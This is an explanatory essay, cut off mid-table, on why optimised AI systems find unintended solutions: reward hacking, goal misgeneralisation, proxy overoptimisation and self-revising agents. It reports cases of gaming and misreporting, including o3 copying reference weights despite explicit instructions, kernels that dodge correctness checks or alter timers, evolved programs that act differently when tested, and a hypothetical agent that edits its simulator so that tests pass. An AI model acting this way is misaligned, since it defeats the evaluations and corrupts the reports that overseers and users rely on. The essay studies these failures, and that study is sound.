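# AI systems that move beyond their designed behaviour in pursuit of efficiency: how it happens and how they can be overseen

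## What does it mean for a learning system to go beyond its programming?

Most artificial intelligence systems in use today are produced by optimisation. Designers choose an objective, which is a quantity to maximise or minimise (a test score, a profit, a running time), and a training procedure then searches for behaviour that does well on it. Nobody writes that behaviour down in advance, and sometimes it is something the designers did not foresee and would not have permitted. People then tend to say that the system has gone "beyond its programming".

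In 1960, when the learning machines in question played draughts, mathematicians and engineers were already arguing over the idea that a machine could go beyond its programming. The phrase covers at least three different events with different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

### Written rules and trained behaviour

In a conventional program, a person writes the rules. A programmer at a parcel company might write that each van goes to the nearest remaining address and that no driver works longer than nine hours. If a van goes somewhere unexpected, the programmer can look through the code for the line that caused it.

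In a trained system the programmer writes a general form with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters, and a procedure for adjusting them. Draughts gives a small example. A program can rate every legal move with a formula such as

score = w₁ × (pieces gained or lost) + w₂ × (command of the pieces) + w₃ × (mobility)

and play the move with the highest rating. If a person picks the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and then leaves them alone, the program plays rigidly, and an opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use the trick for ever. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), set out the next step. As Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described it, the machine stops playing from time to time, goes back over the record of past games, and works out which weights would best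 match the games won as opposed to those lost or drawn. It then plays on with the new weights, and the old tricks may stop working.

In a draughts program of this kind, a person has chosen and named each parameter. The neural networks behind current systems have millions or billions of parameters, few of which individually stand for anything an engineer could name. An engineer can read every parameter's value and still be unable to predict what the system will do.

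The kind of training that matters most here is reinforcement learning. The system meets a situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward; the situation changes and the round begins again. The rule by which the system picks its next action is its policy. Training runs a great many rounds, adds up the reward, and nudges the parameters so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. In symbols, if θ stands for all the parameters together, training looks for the θ that maximises

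J(θ) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E means the average over many runs, and γ is a number below 1 that makes a reward now count for more than the same reward later. A common method estimates which small change of θ would raise J, makes that change, and repeats.

The designers' preferences about behaviour can affect this calculation only through the rewards. Two policies with the same total reward are equal under J, even if one of them would appal the designers.

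Developers usually train a large language model by adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next word in a large body of text well, then apply reinforcement learning. An agent combines such a model with a memory, tools and a workflow so that it can carry out tasks over many steps. The model interprets the situation and proposes what to do. The memory holds notes that last beyond a single task. Tools such as a route planner, a traffic feed or an email account let the model act. The workflow sets the order of the steps, for instance reading the day's orders, drafting a schedule, checking it against the drivers' hours and sending it out. Changing any of these parts can change what the agent does, even if the model's parameters stay the same.

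### One scheduler, three kinds of surprise

Suppose a parcel company trains a scheduler in a simulation of its city. The objective is the share of parcels that arrive by their promised hour.

After a while the training produces schedules in which two vans meet at a petrol station and swap parcels. Nobody at the company had thought of this, but it saves time and the drivers do not mind. A worse result of the training is that the scheduler leaves late parcels in the depot for good, because delivering one can no longer raise the score and might take twenty minutes away from parcels that could still arrive on time. On-time deliveries rise from 91 to 96 per cent, but some customers never receive their parcels. Both behaviours are unforeseen solutions to a fixed objective, found by the same search. Researchers call the harmful sort reward hacking, or specification gaming, which means getting a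 high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

A system can also learn a goal that differs from its objective. In the training city, the parcels with the earliest promised delivery times all happened to go to the centre. "Earliest first" and "centre first" therefore produced the same schedules and the same score, so training on the score could not distinguish between them. When the company opened in a second city, the early parcels were for a hospital on the ring road, but the vans drove to the centre. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The company could detect it from the drop in the second city's score, whereas the shelved parcels had raised the score and would have looked like an improvement to a manager who watched only the figures.

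A separate case is a system that changes after release. Suppose the company rebuilds the scheduler as a self-evolving agent, which updates parts of itself from experience. It writes notes to its memory from the drivers' reports and is allowed to revise its own workflow. In January the company tests it and finds nothing wrong. In February a driver reports that a parcel left with a neighbour counts as delivered, and the agent records this in its memory. By April its workflow sends every parcel for a street to a single hallway. The objective and the model's parameters are the same as in January, but the memory and workflow have changed, so the January tests did not cover the system now in use.

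A single incident can involve more than one of these. The crowded hallway, for example, was also an unforeseen way of getting parcels counted as delivered. The distinction is still useful when someone has to fix the problem, because the remedies differ. A better measure of lateness would have helped the parcels left in the depot, but not the second city, where the measure was fine and the training was too narrow. Preventing the crowded hallway would have required someone to review the agent's revisions as it made them.

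### Two meanings of efficiency

In one sense, "efficiency" describes how training reaches a score, whatever the score measures. Other things being equal, a policy that collects its reward in three steps scores higher than one that takes thirty, because the discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. Trial and error will also often find a simple trick before it finds a long sequence of competent actions. The scheduler that shelves late parcels is efficient in this sense, although its objective doesn't include cost.

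In the other sense, efficiency is itself the objective. The company tells the system to cut fuel use, wages or minutes per stop, and the system can then sacrifice anything the company left out of that objective, such as the drivers' rest or the condition of the parcels. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

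Both senses often apply to the same system. If the objective is to minimise minutes per stop, the easiest way to do that may be to throw the parcel over the gate.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The classic denial that a machine can go beyond its programming comes from Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she translated a French article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned and never completed, and added long notes of her own. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) gives in its first published version, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the Engine's powers. It had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". (Later writers often date the notes to 1842, but that is the year of the French original; the notes came out in October 1843, according to Classics in the History of Psychology.)

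Alan Turing took up Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He granted that the evidence she had gave her no reason to believe that the Engine could learn. But he pointed out that the Engine was a universal machine, which could imitate any other digital computer if it had enough storage and speed. If any digital computer can learn, then in principle the Engine could have learned too. He then turned to a version of the objection that is easier to test, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", because he had not done the calculation or had done it in a hurry. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are prone, the assumption that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences.

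Turing expected critics to say that a machine deserves no credit for surprising people. That may be a fair answer in a debate about whether machines think, but it doesn't help a person who has to oversee one, because the overseer's ignorance causes the damage regardless of who deserves the credit. Turing had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict its reply to an untried number.

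Turing also proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it with punishments and rewards. Events shortly before a punishment would become less likely to recur, and events that led up to a reward would become more likely. He expected that machines would soon modify their own programs in light of results. Early in the paper, he also wanted to allow for a machine that works although its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they arrived at it largely by experiment. This describes a modern neural network fairly well, and it makes Lovelace's phrase "know how to order" harder to apply. Engineers know how to order a search for a policy that schedules ten thousand parcels well, even though nobody knows how to order a machine to do the scheduling step by step.

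### Wiener and Samuel

In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM published an account of his draughts program, which gave the argument a working example. The next year, Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, IBM's draughts machines could play markedly better than the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker.

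A game of draughts is limited evidence for such a large conclusion. The machine could weigh only a fixed list of factors, as Wiener admitted, and its endgame was clumsy because it followed the same strategy at every stage. The program's reputation also exceeded its ability. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, it left the false impression that draughts was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years. Still, a person had written a program that learned to play better than he did, with tactics he could not have listed beforehand.

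In Wiener's essay, machines escape human control mostly because they act faster than people can understand them. He allowed that people may in principle come to understand any part of a machine's behaviour, but the machine may have finished by then, as a car may hit a wall before the driver can react. He also doubted that a stop button would be enough, because a person who can switch a machine off may not know when to do it. He compared this overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because no signal tells him what position his body is in. If a machine's actions are that fast and cannot be undone, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His gravest case was a learning machine that trains on war games in order to direct a nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game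 differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

His audience was anxious. American manufacturing had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later (Hong, 2004, *Man and Machine in the 1960s*).

Samuel replied impatiently in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He was still as critical in later draft comments on Wiener's work, where Samuel (1981) saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer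 for man's failings".

Samuel has the stronger argument about the will. Nothing in the draughts program or the parcel scheduler requires one, and his reply counts against the most lurid part of Wiener's essay, which likens intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters. But the argument about time does not require a will either, since the bottle factory has none and its owner still goes bankrupt. The two men disagreed less about who is at fault than their tone suggests. Wiener told an interviewer, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" about what machines can and cannot do. Samuel endorsed an early remark of Wiener's that the dangers of the machine are those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form.

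Samuel's idea of "subsidiary intentions" is still useful because it helps show where the problem arises. Unless it breaks down, a trained system always does what its code, parameters and inputs dictate. The scheduler that shelves late parcels follows its instructions, but it departs from something the company intended and failed to specify. The specification here includes the objective, the training conditions and any rule for later change. In the depot, the objective did not account for how late a late parcel was. In the second city, the training conditions had not separated two goals, only one of which the company meant. In the hallway case, the company had specified the rule by which the agent revises its own notes and workflow, so by Samuel's reasoning every revision was a subsidiary intention of the company's, even though nobody there had read any of them.

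## Why does optimisation produce behaviour that nobody designed?

Designers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they train AI systems on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. A parcel company that wants satisfied customers, for example, might count on-time deliveries. Before training, a proxy is often a good guide because it rises and falls with the real goal, but it becomes less reliable once a system is optimised to increase it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) traces this observation to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The adage doesn't explain why the measure fails, how soon it fails, or how much damage follows.

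### A hundred staff hours

Suppose the parcel company has 100 staff hours to divide between speed (s) and safety checks (c). The true value of a split is √s + √c, so each extra hour on either task adds a little less than the hour before. The company has no figure for safety, and its objective includes only √s.

| Hours on speed | Hours on checks | Unused | Proxy, √s | True value, √s + √c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
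| 20 | 20 | 60 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

The company starts on the top row. Putting the 60 spare hours into speed raises both the proxy and true value, which goes from 8.9 to 13.4, so anyone who compared the two figures at this stage would conclude that the proxy works. Once the spare hours are gone, the proxy can rise further only if hours are taken from the checks. Taking all 20 raises the proxy from 8.9 to 10 and cuts true value from 13.4 to 10. The last hour taken adds the least to the proxy (0.05) and lowers true value the most (0.95). The optimiser removes the safety checks only because they use up hours and have a weight of zero in the proxy.

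*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, the world has several attributes, more of each is always better, and a constraint such as limited time, money or attention stops them all from increasing at once. A human gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot increases it as far as it can. If the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value, as the checks did. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it, use the freed resource to increase something in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

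Their main theorem reaches a worse conclusion. The robot will eventually push true value below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the human, for example because each attribute brings less and less value for the resource it uses. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The staff hours don't meet the second condition, because the hours spent on checks can't fall below zero. The company ends at 10, still slightly better off than at the start. A debt would have no such limit, because it can keep growing.

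Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked through the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The objective could include only two of them. Whichever two the designers chose, true value ended lower than it started.

### Why safe proxies are rare

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is free of this danger altogether. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some two policies, π and π′, come out in opposite orders:

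J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

where J is a policy's expected total reward. If no such two policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. The staff-hours objective fails at once, because the 100/0 split beats 80/20 on the proxy and is worth less.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1 when clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that omits only the kitchen is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, because no two sets produce a reversal. But even this small omission makes the proxy hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both measures. Cleaning the whole house with probability 0.4, and otherwise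 nothing, has an average true value of 1.2 but averages only 0.8 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks it below cleaning only the attic.

More generally, Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies contains every small variation around some policy, two reward functions can be unhackable on it only if one of them is constant or they rank all the policies identically. The argument is easiest to follow if policies can include a coin toss between two others. Suppose the true reward and the proxy agree on the best and worst policies, but a third policy lies 70 per cent of the way from worst to best by the true reward and 40 per cent by the proxy. A coin toss between the best and worst policies lies at 50 per cent by both, so it is better than the third policy by the proxy but worse by the true reward. To avoid any such reversal, the two percentages must match for every policy, which means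 the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically.

If a system can choose from only a finite set of policies, then for any true reward there is some unhackable proxy that is neither a copy of that reward nor a constant. This applies, for example, to a scheduler that may choose only among twelve approved timetables.

The definition is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a reversal even if training would never encounter it, and a hackable proxy by no means guarantees that hacking will occur. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what that policy earned. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets this definition beside the stricter one. Whether an outcome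 counts as hacking then depends heavily on the reference policy. Losing all safety checks does not count when compared with the company's starting split, because 10 is more than 8.9, but compared with the 80/20 split it is a loss of a quarter of the value.

### How far a score can be pushed

In the training of language models, the proxy is often a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimised against such a score. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements required, so the study used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters,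 learned from those labels. The study then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They expressed the amount of optimisation as a KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the original one. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes it than the old policy did, and average this over the new policy's answers. If d is the square root of that figure, the gold score R followed

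R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Roughly, α is the rate at which optimisation improves the gold score at first, and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, then tested its prediction at 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, though a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

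These results are from 2022 and come from models of the GPT-3 generation, with a network in place of the human judges. Those models are now dated, but later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model.

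Simple random noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, bell-shaped noise of equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy score would be real, so the true reward would still rise, at half the rate. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise has some other shape or another mechanism is at work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a likely mechanism, in which strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's scores are least reliable.

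*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how optimisation can produce behaviour that nobody designed. A model gives two ordinary answers 49 per cent of the time each and an odd one 2 per cent of the time. The reward is six parts true acceptability and four parts a spurious feature, and the odd answer scores highest because of the spurious part. Reward and acceptability correlate over the model's normal output, so a spot check would find nothing wrong. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is its reward and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. If the odd answer's reward is 0.1 higher than that of either ordinary answer, a λ of 0.026 is enough to raise it from 2 per cent of the output to about half.

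### Data, information and tools

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward over the original policy is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so a developer should let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of the data. A smaller budget leaves gains unclaimed, and a larger one risks training on the proxy's mistakes.

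Because of the logarithm, once data are the bottleneck, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The derivation drastically simplifies the problem by treating the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a bell curve. But Aouad and colleagues report that the formula accounts for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge.

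A bolder finding, from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), is a lower bound on how much information about the designer's wishes a very capable agent's objective must contain to be safe. The agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, not on how they are reached. A result counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold. The threshold lies between the value of an untrained policy, which is useless but harmless, and the much lower value that follows when a capable agent maximises an arbitrary objective. To stay above it, the objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The bound depends on p because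 a safe outcome named in the objective may turn out to be impossible, and the agent then needs a list of substitutes.

In their hypothetical case, an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the code still passes its tests. Even a designer who thought to forbid this could not list every such possibility in advance.

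The theorem holds only under its assumptions, and how worrying its result is depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the list of substitutes might run to millions or billions. Milder guesses make the result less worrying. If the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary-objective baseline is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the bound is about 290 megabytes, which a developer could supply. The theorem also treats the values of different outcomes as unrelated. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within a group of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and real learners do better than that. Developers also often train a system for a limited time and then freeze its parameters, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a system behaves like their maximiser.

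Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that employees with several tasks shift their effort towards those the employer can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) extends this economic result to AI, proving that an agent with limited resources puts too little effort into every quality that its evaluation leaves out. Wang and Huang call this inevitable, but "too little" means less than the ideal. The parcel company's 80/20 split is also distorted in this sense, but it is still far better than the starting point.

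Wang and Huang's argument about tools is more worrying. Each of an agent's tools can go wrong alone or in combination with another. If every pair can interact, ten tools give 55 things to check and a hundred give 5,050. A developer who writes three checks per tool would cover 55 per cent of them with ten tools and 6 per cent with a hundred. The argument would be weaker if one end-to-end test could catch many bad combinations at once, because Wang and Huang assume that each quality takes a separate minimum effort to evaluate.

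### The right reward and the wrong goal

The mechanisms described so far all involve a proxy that differs from what the designers want. Goal misgeneralisation, which sent the parcel vans to the centre of the second city, can occur even when the reward is correct.

The classic experiment, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), used a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, as the designers intended. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level but missed the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so refining the objective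 would not have helped.

More varied training did help. The more often the experimenters placed the coin at random, the less often the agent ignored it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over just the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. This remedy is easy for developers who already know that the coin's position matters, but the parcel company did not know that its early deliveries all went to the city centre.

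*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, which lies at the end of the level in all but one level in a thousand. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, so training that only gets within a thousandth of the best possible average can still produce it. The paper proposes training the agent to minimise its worst regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result in a level. A level where the agent misses the coin then counts in full, however rare it is. The paper proves that this method resists the failure, but the training must still be able to produce such levels.

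Another proposal, in *CoinRun* (2023), is an agent that keeps learning in the new levels without reward information and reportedly learns to go for the coin. But this means the agent in use is no longer the one its developers tested. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the original definition of the concept requires the misguided policy to earn a low true reward but doesn't specify how low.

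### Optimising less

If hard optimisation breaks the proxy, an obvious response is to optimise less hard. A quantiliser does this by ranking the actions in a trusted base distribution, such as the things a human operator might do, and drawing at random from the top share q. By the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If q is 10 per cent, a disastrous action that humans take once in a thousand times is chosen at most once in a hundred. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, whereas a hard optimiser might pick only bad apples.

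This protection means the system gives up the best actions along with the worst. The risk also accumulates. If each decision has a one in a hundred chance of disaster, a hundred independent decisions have a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Somebody also has to supply the trusted distribution and choose the cut-off. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where the distribution would come from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) sets the cut-off in advance and lists adapting it from experience as an open question.

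Developers of language models more often use a penalty on KL divergence, which keeps the new policy close to the original. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did no better than stopping training early, because the gold score at a given distance from the original policy was the same with or without it. They warned that this finding might depend on their experimental settings.

A KL penalty can also fail outright, depending on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the penalty works if large errors are extremely rare ("light-tailed") and can fail if they are only fairly rare ("heavy-tailed"). Suppose that under the original policy a worthless answer with a proxy reward of x turns up with probability 1/x³. If 1 per cent of the new policy's output is an answer with a reward of a million, the KL divergence rises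 by about 0.36 units and the average reward by 10,000. If the answer's reward is a billion, the divergence rises by 0.57 units and the average reward by ten million. The penalty grows far more slowly than the reward, and the added reward brings the user nothing of value. With bell-shaped errors, the penalty would outgrow the reward and prevent this.

Kwa and colleagues measured some reward models and found their errors consistent with the light-tailed case, but they cautioned that future sources of reward might differ. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses a different measure, the Rényi divergence, which penalises large shifts towards rare outputs more heavily. It proves that, for a broad class of tails, limiting this divergence also limits how far the proxy reward can grow, though the bounded reward may still be a poor proxy.

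Researchers disagree about how much performance is worth giving up. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, however little information the designer supplies, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimisation does better than an untrained policy. They call this Goldilocks' Law, but it gives no way of finding the right amount. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation restricts all of a system's planning, good and bad alike, and is unlikely to be worth the lost performance. It argues that a more promising method is to train the system only on outcomes within a short horizon and use a person's approval in place of later outcomes. This removes the incentive for elaborate schemes over many steps, but a good long-term plan can then earn reward only if the person recognises it as good.

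### Learning the objective from people

Another reply is to learn objectives from human judgements instead of writing them by hand. Reward models are already learned this way, and they failed in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. A learned objective is still a proxy. The stronger version of the reply is to have people keep correcting the learned objective while the system works.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give this idea some mathematical support. In the parcel company, a manager could review the split after every ten hours and set the objective to whichever task had fewer hours. Once the 60 spare hours were assigned, each task would have 50 hours in total, which gives the maximum value of 14.1. Their general result guarantees improvement if the human keeps choosing the attributes that matter most at the moment. It requires that the system does not waste resources, changes the world slowly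 compared with how fast people react, and leaves them able to change its objective. If the system may waste resources, the best available guarantee comes from switching it off at once.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* takes a more modest approach, using human feedback to repair a faulty proxy reward. It proves that optimising the repaired proxy leaves the true reward no lower than under a reference policy. All such schemes need continuing human attention. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the cycle that uses up this attention, in which a policy exploits the evaluator, people repair it, and further optimisation adapts to the repair.

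### When a proxy is good enough

Not every proxy is dangerous. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that a single number can perfectly capture the ordering that a particular task needs. In draughts, winning is the purpose of the game, so a program that trains on wins can't find an easier substitute within the rules. A rough proxy is also adequate when the system has few options, when its errors are light-tailed, or when there are still idle hours to use up. Despite their impossibility results, Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice with some care. They recommended using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before release.

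It is hard to know when the idle hours have run out. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they could consult a gold model at every step. A developer who watches only the proxy sees it rise from 4.5 to 8.9 and then to 10, and has to measure something else to discover that the company gave up its safety checks to get the last part of that rise.

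## What do systems do when told to make something faster, cheaper or more profitable?

A program can get a good running time by skipping the work or doing it before the timing starts, because a clock only measures what happens while it is running. Running time still looks like one of the safest objectives, because a programmer who asks for faster code does want it and can time it, whereas the parcel company had to guess what its customers wanted. Profit causes a different problem, because the figure can be accurate and still leave out harm to people such as customers.

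### Circuits and creatures from evolutionary search

Some of the oldest cases come from evolutionary search, which scores candidate designs, discards the worst and makes altered copies of the best. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used it to design a circuit on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using at most 100 cells and no clock, the regular pulse that normally keeps the parts of a circuit in step. After a few thousand generations, it did this almost perfectly with fewer than 40 cells. Some of these cells had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. It relied on physical effects in the silicon that a human designer would have tried to suppress. It also depended on the test conditions, and became less reliable on another part of the chip or at a different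 temperature.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects similar stories from researchers in the field. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that he expected to walk or crawl to a target. Evolution instead produced tall, rigid creatures that reached it by falling over. Sims then made taller creatures start further away.

In another case from the collection, experimenters were breeding self-copying programs and wanted to ban any mutation that sped up copying. As a safety check, the system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and rejected the mutant if the rate had risen. Programs evolved that passed by not copying in the test environment. When the experimenters removed the cues that identified the test, programs evolved that stopped copying at random, and some of them passed by luck. The experimenters eventually had to track copying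 rates in the live population.

Researchers submitted these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such things happen. The best evidence on frequency comes from attempts to speed up computer code.

### Sakana's withdrawn speed-ups

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on the graphics processors that train and run AI models. A faster kernel saves money every time it runs. A kernel's speed is usually measured against the kernels in PyTorch, a standard software library.

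In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to translate PyTorch code into kernels and evolutionary search to improve them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations, but only 1.24 and 1.4 times for two complete vision models. Sakana had already discarded some early results because the system had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run.

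Sakana published the kernels, so outsiders could check them. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user found that some of them exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. Sakana confirmed this within days, apologised and promised to revise its paper. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a one-line summary of a Nikkei Asia report, gives Ha's preliminary estimate of the real speedup as 10 to 100 per cent.

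The problem extended beyond Sakana's own test code. The company's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), shows that kernels with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times can pass the checks in KernelBench, the most widely used public benchmark for this work. The paper introduces a stricter benchmark to replace it.

### Cheating after a clear instruction

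Sakana's system used an evolutionary search, which keeps whatever scores well. Language models working alone on a task have done similar things. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models often cheated in its tests of software and AI research. The US standards agency NIST quotes METR as observing that models raised their scores by altering the tests or scoring code, or by finding an existing answer.

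In one of METR's tasks, a model must speed up a script that trains another model, while leaving the resulting parameters almost unchanged. The score depends on the script's running time. A model can cheat by skipping the training and handing in the reference copy of the finished parameters. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small independent replication, reports that METR found cheating in almost every run of this task by OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model. The replication found it in all 10 of its runs. Telling o3 explicitly not to copy the reference model made no difference. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number to 3 out of 10, but o3 returned to cheating when the experimenter instead presented the task as a request from a colleague.

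The drop from ten to three is unlikely to be due to chance. But with only ten runs, the true rate after the warning could be anywhere from under 10 to over 60 per cent. The counts also depend on another language model, which classified the runs as cheating or not, and the experimenter had checked its accuracy on only a few examples.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the models know that users do not want this behaviour and do it anyway. The replication supports this, because an explicit instruction failed to prevent the behaviour and o3 can hardly have misunderstood it. NIST does not consider whether the model understood the evaluator's intent when it judges whether an evaluation is valid. An unintended solution spoils the measurement either way, and it makes models that followed the instructions look worse by comparison. A buyer of faster code is similarly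 affected whether or not the model understood, but someone deciding whether to give the model more access also needs to know whether it will ignore a clear instruction.

### How common are false speed-ups in 2026?

Lin, Modi and colleagues at Nvidia produced one of the largest counts. They ran a group of AI agents on kernel problems drawn from 124 current AI models, as Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe. Automatic checks and a language-model judge rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent of a total of about 4,000. The most common reasons were:

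| What the kernel did | Submissions | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated less precisely than the problem required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
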